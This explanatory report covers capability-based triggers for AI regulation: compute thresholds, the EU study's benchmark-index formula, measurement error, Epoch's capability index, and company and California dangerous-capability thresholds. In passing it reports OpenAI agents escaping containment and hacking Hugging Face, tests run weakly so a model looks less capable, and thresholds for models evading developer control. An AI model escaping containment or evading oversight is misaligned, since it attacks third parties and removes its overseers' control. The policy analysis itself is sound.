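# Capability Tests as Triggers for AI Regulation

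## What a capability trigger is and why it is proposed

A capability trigger is a legal rule under which obligations apply to an AI model once its measured abilities reach a stated level. Most laws on advanced AI instead use a compute trigger, under which obligations apply once a developer has used more than a stated number of arithmetic operations to train the model. Lawmakers chose compute because it is easy to count and, for some years, tracked ability fairly well. Interest in measuring ability directly has grown as developers have learned to build very strong models with less computation than those laws assume.

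A law's trigger determines whether the law applies, which is separate from what it requires. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose "foundation model" with more than 10^26 operations. Its duties include publishing a transparency report with each new model above that threshold. A legislature can change the trigger or the duties without changing the other, and a law can fail because of either one.

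### Compute, benchmarks and evaluations

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training repeatedly adjusts using data. The total arithmetic this requires is the model's training compute, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a developer would need about 53,000 chips running continuously for ten weeks to reach 10^26 FLOP, and a tenth as many to reach 10^25.

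How to calculate the total is more settled than what to include in it. Developers first train a model on a lot of text, which is called "pre-training", and then refine it through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good answers). Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, partly because the later stages usually added only about 1% more compute, and 14% in the largest case they knew of. A recital of the EU AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

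A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as exam questions with known answers. Any single benchmark covers a narrow range of skills, and most saturate within years or even months, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by estimating model ability and benchmark difficulty together on one numerical scale, so that models can be compared even if they never took the same tests. A single ability score of this kind is a capability index. The research group Epoch AI publishes one, and its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with an uncertainty range of about 151.5 to 158.4.

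"Capability evaluation" is a broader term that covers any organised attempt to find out what a model can do. Evaluators may run benchmarks. They may also give the model tools and see whether it can break into a practice computer network, a test that takes staff, time and a good deal of judgement.

### Where current laws draw the line

An August 2026 analysis from the Center for Data Innovation, *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, compares the enacted thresholds. A later California bill, AB 1, would lower the state's threshold to 10^25, according to *RTFB*, Mowshowitz's (2026) close reading of the bill.

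| Law or bill | Compute line | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 FLOP | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | 10^26 FLOP | Enacted |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | Enacted |
| Great American AI Act (US federal) | 10^26 FLOP | Discussion draft |
| California AB 1 (ASSURE Act) | 10^25 FLOP | Introduced 7 December 2026 |

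The American threshold of 10^26 comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked. No model on the market had crossed it at the time. EU law already treats compute as a proxy for capability. A model that crosses 10^25 is only presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer may rebut that presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

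California adds a second condition based on the company rather than the model. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as the National Law Review explains. These firms must write, follow and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Developers that meet only the compute threshold have lighter transparency duties, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. AB 1 would replace the revenue test with a test of whether a developer spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. It would also expand developers' duties. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) lists state-assigned evaluators working inside the largest developers and a 24-hour deadline for every frontier developer to report serious incidents.

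### The case for counting compute, as it stood in 2024

Heim and Koessler made the fullest argument for compute triggers, and it rests on a chain of correlations. More training compute lowers a model's loss, its error in predicting text, in regular patterns that researchers call scaling laws. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it. People will also use it more widely and rely on it more, so its failures will do more harm.

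Their other arguments for a compute threshold were practical. A developer can easily count operations and can estimate the total before training begins, which gives a regulator early warning. The company that rents out the chips can confirm the figure without learning the developer's secrets. Evading the threshold is unattractive because using less compute with the same training method produces a weaker model. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also automatically exempts small firms.

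Heim and Koessler called compute an "imperfect proxy" for danger and proposed using it only as an "initial filter". A developer that exceeds the compute threshold would notify the regulator and test the model, and the results would help determine what safeguards it needs. They considered using capability evaluations as the filter but rejected them, at least for the time being, because a filter has to work early and at low cost, and nobody can evaluate a model that does not exist yet.

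In late 2024, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* made the same point against California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who had questioned whether cost and computation were the right basis for regulation. Without a cheap way to decide which models to test, it argued, every new model would need expensive dangerous-capability tests, which large companies could afford and startups could not. That argument still has force, but it relied on the observation, now dated, that the leading language models had consistently been the ones with the most training compute.

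### Why a fixed compute line now misses its target

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, disclosed figures that developers normally keep secret. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that some of these had advanced the state of the art. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a line from the article: "In many cases they used considerably less." The post also reports the company's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, so the low totals are not explained by counting only pretraining.

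"Most" leaves room for exceptions. A commenter under that post guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded 10^26. If so, SB 53 still covers the company, because one model over the threshold makes its developer a "frontier developer". But the duty to publish a transparency report applies to each frontier model, so it would not cover the capable models below the threshold. The disclosure is also relevant to Heim and Koessler's point about checking. Outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute, which suggests that the public could not verify it, even if a chip provider might be able to.

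Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish concluded the same day that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone may miss strong models, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said Anthropic had been recommending 10^25 since June. He expected the lower threshold to burden Anthropic more than most of its rivals, which makes the advice somewhat easier to trust. He also wanted regulators to look beyond the size of single training runs to what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

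McCandlish's example of a case the compute threshold missed is less clear-cut. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and he attributed the law's failure to cover the episode to that threshold. But according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the incident fell short of SB 53's threshold for reporting. Bauer-Kahan says it is unclear whether any of the year's incidents met that reporting threshold. If the definition of a reportable incident was the problem, the fault lay in the law's duties, and changing the trigger would not have fixed it. AB 1 would change both the trigger and the duties.

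Reinforcement learning is another problem, because it can greatly raise a model's abilities without changing its pre-training loss. This breaks the link between loss and ability in the 2024 argument. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports data from Kaplan in which three successive Claude Sonnet models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly identical pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had better pre-training loss than o3, a model built to reason at length before answering, but scored 137 to o3's 149. The comparison is rough, since the two companies measure loss on different data and the index scores come from different test settings. But the gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is large, and it is the opposite of what their pre-training loss would predict.

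Models like o3 do much of their computing when a user asks a question, and a count that stops at the end of training also leaves this out. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before. The pace changed in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning arrived. This timing suggests that these methods may have contributed to the faster rise, but does not prove it.

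Developers can also stay under the threshold through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model learns much of the large one's behaviour at a fraction of the cost. Pruning (deleting parameters) and quantization (storing them less precisely) also make a large model smaller and cheaper. The Center for Data Innovation points out that two models with the same abilities can therefore face different rules.

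Some risky models that fall below the threshold do not support the case for a capability trigger. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gave the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models SB 53 would not have covered, even though US government testers found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable American models. Being easy to hijack is a weakness in a model's defences, which a test of its capabilities would not necessarily detect.

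A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) started from xAI's Grok-3 of February 2025, the first model estimated to have passed 10^26 FLOP, and projected how many would follow from trends in investment, chip prices and the number of models released each year.

| Models above 10^26 FLOP | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
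|---|---|---|---|
| By 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| By 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

These counts include only "notable" models, such as highly cited or state-of-the-art ones, and treat all versions refined from one pre-training run as a single model. A law that counted each version would cover more. But the median scenario assumes that the largest training runs keep growing 4.6-fold a year, and Kaplan's disclosure is some reason to expect the early counts to be lower than forecast. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) separately forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028. Either way, a threshold meant for a handful of systems ends up covering many more, including many that are by then well behind the best.

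Changing the compute threshold does not solve this problem. Heim and Koessler recognized that efficiency gains are a reason to lower it, while the growing number of models above it is a reason to raise it. Lowering it to 10^25, as AB 1 would, covers the efficient Claude models but also many weaker ones. The bill's spending test spares smaller companies the strictest duties, but it sorts developers by budget without regard to how dangerous their models are. This is why some propose measuring capability directly. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on risk-relevant capabilities and update it regularly.

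### Two kinds of capability trigger

A general trigger covers every model that scores above a set threshold on a capability index or similar overall measure. It is based on the assumption that broadly stronger models carry more risk, including risks nobody has thought of yet. However, it will cover some strong models that are harmless in practice, and it can miss a specialised model with a modest overall score and one very dangerous skill.

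A dangerous-capability trigger depends on testing directly whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon, break into a defended network, or carry out AI research without people. This is much closer to the harm the law is meant to prevent. But it requires a separate test and threshold for each danger, and it offers no protection against dangers no one has written a test for.

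Both face much the same practical difficulties. Someone has to turn a score with an error range into a yes or no, and decide what a developer must do before there is a finished model to test. A test run with too little effort will make a model look weaker than it is, and a developer who wants to stay unregulated has a motive to run one, so it matters who does the testing and who checks their work. Tests also become less useful over time, and the problem may be getting worse. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), by evaluators at the nonprofit METR, reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. Keeping the questions secret stops developers from training on them, but it also makes a result harder to contest. Models change after testing, when other people fine-tune them or distil new ones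 from them, and an outside inspector may see little of this. The objection from 2024 also still needs an answer, because unless every new model takes the full set of tests, some simpler rule has to pick out the ones that do.

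## Turning benchmark scores into a legal line

The EU AI Act already has a capability trigger. It places extra obligations on models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced general-purpose models, but it gives no formula for identifying them. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* is the most detailed published attempt at one. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, which published it in October 2025 in its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. It is not Commission policy. They leave the enforcement authority to decide where the line goes, and they treat whether their method suits legal classification as outside their scope.

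### Choosing the tests

Hobbhahn and colleagues want benchmarks that the field generally accepts, and suggest more than 100 citations as a rough sign of acceptance, though they admit that such signs are arbitrary. Each benchmark should measure either general ability or a skill that the others miss. It must not be saturated, which they define as the three best models scoring within one percentage point of the maximum. Developers must be able to download all of the questions so that they can test their own models. A test is probably impractical if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days. The regulator should then choose a fixed subset of it.

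The proposal includes six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro is a broad exam with ten answer options per question. GPQA-diamond has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. MATH-level-5 contains the hardest problems from the MATH dataset, and HumanEval tests short programming tasks. The other two, subsets of SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, test whether a model can work as an agent on software and machine-learning projects.

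The worked formula uses only the first four, so it does not measure how well a model works as an agent. The authors also suspected that HumanEval had stopped separating the best models by May 2025. They recommend revising the whole basket every six months.

### From four scores to one number

The study standardises the four scores because a plain average would treat a percentage point on each test as equally meaningful. If most models score between 30% and 50% on one test, and between 10% and 95% on another, a ten-point lead is more impressive on the first. For each test, the study takes a model's score, x, subtracts the average score of all the models, m, and divides the difference by s, a measure of how widely the models' scores vary. The result, (x − m)/s, shows how far above or below average the model is, in units of s.

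The next step is principal component analysis, or PCA, which treats each model as a point in a space with one axis per test. A model that does well on one test usually does well on the others, so the points form a long, thin cloud instead of the round one that unrelated tests would produce. PCA finds the direction of the cloud's long axis. This direction is given by the set of test weights, with squares adding up to 1, for which the models' weighted totals vary the most. A model's position along this axis is its first component, or PC1. The second component is measured along the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first.

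PCA only finds where models differ, so calling PC1 "general capability" is an interpretation. It is a reasonable one here because a higher score on any of the four tests raises PC1. Hobbhahn and colleagues ran the four tests on 33 models and found that PC1 accounted for 69% of the variation in scores, while the next two components accounted for 18% and 6%. The four standardised tests contributed almost equally to PC1, with shares between 23% and 26%.

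Folding the averages and spreads into the weights gives a formula that anyone can apply to raw scores, written as fractions of 1:

**Score = 2.60P + 3.27G + 2.30L + 1.98H − 5.25**

Here P is the model's score on MMLU-Pro, G on GPQA-diamond, L on MATH-level-5 and H on HumanEval. The scale runs from −5.25 for a model that gets everything wrong to 4.90 for a perfect one. GPQA-diamond has the largest weight because the models' scores varied least on it.

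The idea of building an index from benchmarks comes from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024). Researchers usually find a scaling law by training several models of different sizes from one family. Ruan and colleagues instead collected benchmark results for 77 existing models from 21 families. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three explained about 97%. Within each family, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but families differed in how much ability they got from the same compute. Ruan and colleagues proposed that models share a small set of underlying abilities and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities. If that is right, an index built from benchmarks captures the efficiency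 gains that a compute trigger misses.

### Setting the line

The formula ranks models, but a law also needs a cut-off. Hobbhahn and colleagues set it with a reference model, an existing model that the regulator considers to be on the border. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99. These are some of the results in their table:

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Index |
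|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 0.813 | 0.717 | 0.730 | 0.951 | 2.792 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.714 | 0.449 | 0.603 | 0.823 | 1.108 |
| **GPT-4o (reference)** | 0.735 | 0.439 | 0.476 | 0.902 | **0.993** |
| Mistral Large | 0.697 | 0.419 | 0.556 | 0.866 | 0.942 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.632 | 0.444 | 0.521 | 0.878 | 0.798 |

A new model that scored 0.70, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.90 on the four tests, in the order of the formula, would have an index of 1.82 + 1.64 + 1.38 + 1.78 − 5.25 = 1.37, so the trigger would cover it. If it scored 0.38 instead of 0.50 on GPQA-diamond, which is about 24 fewer correct answers, and the same on the other tests, its index would fall to 0.97 and the trigger would no longer cover it.

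The second result is so close to the line that rounding matters. With weights rounded to two decimals, GPT-4o scores 0.98 instead of 0.99, so a regulator would have to publish more digits. The choice of method matters too. The study offers a simpler version, with weights of about 0.25 for each test on a scale from 0 to 1, and suggests that it loses very little. Averaging the raw scores this way gives the weaker version of the new model 0.645 and GPT-4o 0.638, which puts the new model back above the line.

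The choice of reference model matters far more than either. With GPT-4o as the reference, nine of the 33 models score at or above the line, but only two would with o1-preview. The authors call GPT-4o an arbitrary choice as of February 2025, and by July they thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic. Newer models have since far surpassed all of these. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now scores 96.3% on GPQA-diamond, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, compared with GPT-4o's 44%. No statistical method can choose the reference model, because the choice depends on how many developers the law should cover and how much risk is acceptable.

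### Sparing weak models the expensive tests

Hobbhahn and colleagues add a screen so that weak models can stop early. They describe its percentages as illustrative.

1. The developer runs MMLU-Pro. If the model scores below 65%, the regulator assumes that it lacks high-impact capabilities, and testing ends.
2. The developer runs GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, where the cut-offs are 40% and 45%.
3. The remaining models take the rest of the tests, including the costly agent tests, and receive an overall score.

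This partly answers the 2024 objection that a capability trigger would force every new model through expensive testing. Most developers run MMLU-Pro anyway. If failing either test is enough to end the testing, 19 of the 33 models in the study's table would stop at the first stage and three more at the second. None of those 22 models is above the line.

The wording of the second stage is unclear about whether testing ends when a model falls short on one test or only when it falls short on both. This affects the example above, since a model with 38% on GPQA-diamond and 60% on MATH-level-5 misses only one cut-off.

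The screen can also exclude a model that the formula would rank highly. A model with 64% on MMLU-Pro and 90% on everything else would have an index of about 3.2, higher than any model in the table, but it would drop out at the first stage. Such uneven scores may be unlikely, but failed test runs are a realistic way for a strong model to be screened out. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, kept running out of tokens (the units of text a model produces) before it submitted an answer. It scored 50% on MMLU-Pro, so the screen would have excluded it.

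### Measurement error near the line

A benchmark is a sample of the questions its designers could have asked, so a model's score depends partly on luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to apply ordinary sampling statistics to language model tests. For a model that answers a share p of N questions correctly, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/N. GPQA-diamond has 198 questions, so a model scoring near 50% has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, part of an open-source collection of tests that Hobbhahn and colleagues link to, lists a standard error of 3.4 points for a model scoring 65%.

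Multiplying GPQA-diamond's 3.6-point error by its weight of 3.27 gives an error of 0.12 on the index. HumanEval, with 164 questions, has an error of about 0.05 on the index for a model scoring 90%. The combined error is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, or roughly 0.125.

Mistral Large scores 0.05 below GPT-4o, less than half a standard error. These tests cannot establish which is more capable, but the law would regulate only one of them. Qwen2.5-72B is about one standard error above the line. If its true level is 1.108, it would still fall below the line on roughly one in six equally good sets of questions.

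How to reduce the error depends on its source. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the variance due to which questions are on the test from the variance due to the model's answers, which can differ each time it is asked the same question. The total variance is the sum of the two.

Repeating a test averages out only the variance in a model's answers between runs, not the variance from the choice of questions. Hobbhahn and colleagues specify three runs for GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, and one for MMLU-Pro. If the variance on GPQA-diamond were split evenly between the two sources, three runs would cut the standard error from 3.6 points to 2.9, and no number of runs could bring it below 2.5.

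A larger question set reduces both kinds of error, but slowly, because halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. For GPQA-diamond that means about 800 questions, and a single one can take an expert more than half an hour to solve. To stay within its cost limit, the study suggests using only 50 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, which would raise the standard error for a model scoring near 50% from 2.2 points to about 7.

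**A margin** lets a regulator accept the error and choose who should bear it. To catch 95% of models whose true level is exactly at the line, the regulator would have to lower the cut-off by about 0.21, to 0.79. This would bring in Mistral Large, but GPT-4o-mini, at 0.798, would then be just above the new cut-off, so a margin changes which models are borderline without eliminating borderline cases. Raising the cut-off by the same amount would protect developers from being wrongly covered, but it would also exempt Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o itself.

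**Paired comparison** looks the most promising. The regulator would compare the new model with the reference model question by question, instead of comparing its total score with a stored number. Models of similar ability tend to get the same questions right, so much of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out. Wang calculates that two models near 50% on HumanEval must differ by 11 points for an ordinary comparison to distinguish them with 95% confidence. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and adding repeated runs reduces it to between 2 and 4. The method suits a trigger with a reference model, provided that the regulator keeps that model's answer to every question and not only a single figure, such as 0.99 for GPT-4o.

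Lawmakers could make the question-sampling error legally irrelevant by defining the line as a score on these particular 198 questions. Wang compares this to a driving theory test whose questions are public. This definition would remove one ground for dispute, but the law would then regulate performance on a test, and a developer could fairly say that its model would have escaped regulation under a different test of equal quality.

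None of these remedies helps if two testers run the test differently. When Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA-diamond scores with its independent results for eight leading models, every difference was small enough to be due to chance. But Epoch AI measured the July 2024 version of Mistral Large at 51.3%, while Hobbhahn and colleagues measured the November version at 41.9%. Differences in test set-up probably explain at least part of the gap, though the newer version could also be worse. Putting 51.3% into the formula would raise Mistral Large to about 1.25, well above the line.

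### How stable the ranking is

The study's annexes test how much the ranking changes when the data change. They use Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair and equals 1 when every pair is in the same order. With 33 models there are 528 pairs, so a tau of 0.97 means that nine pairs changed order.

| Change to the data | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random noise of 2.5 points added to scores | 0.97 |
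| Noise of 5 points | 0.91 |
| Noise of 10 points | 0.82 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| 10 of the 33 models removed | 0.99 |
| 30 of the 33 models removed | 0.81 |

For noise of 10 points the study prints 0.72 as well as 0.82, but only 0.82 corresponds to a whole number of swapped pairs.

Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude that the method is robust enough "for all practical intents and purposes". That is fair for the ranking as a whole, which barely changes when most of the models are left out. The result gives weaker support for a legal line, because most of the 33 models are far from the cut-off and Kendall's tau counts a swap between two weak models the same as a swap between models on opposite sides of it. They also describe the noise they added as large, but the ordinary sampling error for GPQA-diamond, 3.6 points, falls between their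 first two noise levels.

The underlying data are rough. The paper calls the table a proof of concept with "many known failures", and a few missing scores were filled in by statistical estimate. The table gives Llama 2 7B, a small model, 73% on the hardest mathematics problems and GPT-4o 48%, which is almost certainly wrong. Errors like this affect every model's result, because they enter the averages, spreads and weights. A regulator would need a much cleaner table before finalizing the formula.

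### What a single number hides

Because the formula adds the four scores, strength in one subject makes up for weakness in another. Qwen2.5-72B scores higher than GPT-4o because it is much better at mathematics, even though it is worse at programming. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a similar pattern in a larger set of tests, where the first component explained only about half of the variation. A weaker second component distinguished models that are good at agentic tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics, most clearly Anthropic's Claude models.

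The post gives two possible explanations for why one component dominates. A single deep ability may lift performance on everything, or developers may be improving many separate abilities at the same time because customers want them all. The difference matters a great deal for a general trigger, because in the second case a developer could push one ability very far while the index hardly moved. The post treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the second explanation.

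PC1 may also mostly reflect model size. Kearns (2026), in an Oxford master's thesis titled *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the first component in such studies is largely a stand-in for size. Kearns also faults observational scaling laws for ignoring measurement error, and built an alternative that predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately. The criticism about size may apply less to the EU study, where o3-mini and o1-mini, which OpenAI named as small versions, ranked first and third. But it is a real concern for any index fitted mostly to models that share a training recipe.

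The most thorough alternative is ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". The ADeLe Team objects that PCA can only find abilities on which the models in the sample differ. An ability that nearly all of them have, or nearly all lack, adds no variation and disappears from the result. Psychologists can use such methods safely because human abilities have a stable structure, but the population of AI models changes every few months. Hobbhahn and colleagues concede much of this in their list of limits, where they call the populations of models and benchmarks "volatile" and say that nobody has fully shown what the components mean.

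ADeLe starts from a fixed list of abilities instead. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents scoring guides for 18 scales, including logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and understanding other minds. A language model uses the guides to rate how much of each ability a question demands, from 0 to 5 or more. The researchers rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks this way and tested 15 models on them. They calculated each model's ability on a scale from how its success rate fell as demand on that scale rose, so the score doesn't depend on how other models perform. If a model has abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) on four scales and a task demands (0, 4, 1, 0), the model will probably fail because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2.

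This describes an uneven model much better, but a regulator needs a yes-or-no answer. Eighteen ability levels require either 18 cut-offs or a rule for combining them, which brings back the problem of how to weight them. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* uses ADeLe for a related question, whether a model counts as general-purpose under the EU AI Act, and merges measurements from four domains of ability into one score. A developer could also dispute the choice of the 18 scales, which is a judgement, although people can at least read it and argue about it.

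### Linking tests that change

The EU formula only works for the tests it was built on. Replacing HumanEval would change every weight and the meaning of 0.99, so the regulator would have to refit the formula and test the reference model again. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, or ECI, avoids this with its joint scale for tests and models. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks in it. The current formula, from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is:

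**expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))**

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but different values of α. A model whose capability rises from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI is much better at separating models in that range.

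Models that took several of the tests link them together, so a harder benchmark can replace a saturated one on the same scale. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method on 179 models and 38 benchmarks, accepted that one number cannot fully describe a model but found that it predicted most scores well. They also noted that the method is partly arbitrary. It uses each benchmark's average score, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence.

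The ECI gives each score a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time, which is an advantage when setting a legal line. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so every other model's range is relative to those two scores. A law that used GPT-5 as its reference model could therefore require, for example, that a model's whole range lie above 150.

The main legal difficulty is that a model's score can change even if nobody retests the model. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that a score can shift when new results arrive for other models, so a developer could become subject to the law because of a test on someone else's model. A regulator could prevent this by freezing the estimates on a fixed date, but it would then have to choose when to update them. Epoch AI also requires at least four benchmark results per model and acknowledges that the index may underrate highly specialised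 models. It now publishes separate indices for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity, and the cybersecurity index includes hacking benchmarks that the general index leaves out.

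## Triggers based on specific dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability trigger can cover a model that can do one particular harmful thing, even if the model is mediocre at mathematics and programming. AI companies have used thresholds like this in their own safety policies since 2023, and lawmakers have borrowed from those policies.

### How companies define their thresholds

METR proposed frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and the first one appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own, and four more have joined since. METR's survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), found twelve published policies, nine of which set capability thresholds.

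A company starts with a threat model, a plausible account of how an AI model could contribute to a catastrophe. The most common threat models involve biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. The company then works out what ability the model would need to contribute in that way, and this ability becomes the threshold. If tests suggest that a model has the ability, the company must add safeguards, such as better protection against theft of the model or tighter limits on its use.

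OpenAI has two levels for each danger. A model at the "High" level significantly increases an existing risk and needs safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level could create a new kind of threat and needs safeguards even while OpenAI is developing it.

The wording varies a lot between companies, even for the same danger. These are the biology thresholds that four of them had in December 2025, leaving out the levels reserved for more extreme abilities:

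| Company | Who gets the help | How much help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High") | Novices with a basic relevant background | "Meaningful" help with known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic (CBRN-3) | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | "Significantly help" them make and use a weapon | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind (level 1) | Actors with low to medium resources | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
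| Microsoft ("High") | People with medium skill, or experts working on a new threat | "Meaningful uplift" | Not stated |

"Uplift" means the extra ability someone gains from using the model. None of the four thresholds contains a number. The survey notes that xAI and Magic rely much more on benchmark scores than the other companies, whereas Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the science is still changing.

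*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour et al., 2025) advises judging whether an increase in risk is "minimal" or "substantial" against an explicit base case. OpenAI's base case, the tools of 2021, is the clearest of the four because it will never change. If a company instead compared each new model with whatever was already available, its threshold would become harder to cross every year, since each model it released would become part of the base case.

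### From company policy to statute

California's legislature first tried to regulate specific capabilities in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. An early draft, summarized by the legislative database LegiPlex, required a developer to determine before training whether it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability. The draft defined a hazardous capability as the ability to enable harms that would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without the model, such as mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks causing $500 million in damage.

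SB 53 took a lighter approach. In July 2025 its author agreed to amendments that would have made companies' own thresholds part of the law. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis, developers would have had to publish their thresholds, explain how they tested for them and say what they would do if a model reached one. They would also have had 15 days to tell the Attorney General when a model reached one for the first time. The draft defined a "dangerous capability" as the capacity to do any of four things:

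- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- conduct or assist in a cyberattack;
- commit acts that would be serious crimes if a human did them, with limited human intervention;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The committee argued that published thresholds would let outside experts check a company's results by running the same tests. This works when a threshold has a defined test, but two competent testers could easily disagree about what counts as "meaningful" help. The reporting duty also depended on thresholds that developers chose, so a company could avoid reporting by setting them very high.

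The list was too broad in places. For example, "assist in a cyberattack" has no minimum level, so a model that helps someone write a convincing fake email arguably meets it. The list also left out automated AI research, one of the three dangers that companies most often plan for.

By September the legislature had removed much of this. The later Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analysis explains that the bill merged "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of "catastrophic risk", and developers no longer have to report reaching a threshold as an incident. The cyberattack item now covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, which on its face excludes a model that helps a human hacker. The bill also came to exclude risks from information that people can already get from sources other than foundation models, so a developer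 cannot use this exclusion merely because another company's model provides the same information.

Large developers must still describe the thresholds they use. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI similarly requires its signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. In both cases the company defines the threshold, and reaching it affects how the company must behave but doesn't determine whether the law applies.

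AB 1, the California bill of December 2026, again defines "dangerous capability" separately. It also fills the gap in the 2025 list by treating recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) as a catastrophic risk, as Mowshowitz explains. Developers would have to assess their models before using them internally as well as before release, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. The internal assessment matters for AI research because a model can speed up its developer's work without being released. But AB 1 still uses compute to determine which models it covers, so a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations would not be covered.

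The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would ban AI systems based on their capabilities. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. In November, the magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* that the bill would cover existing systems.

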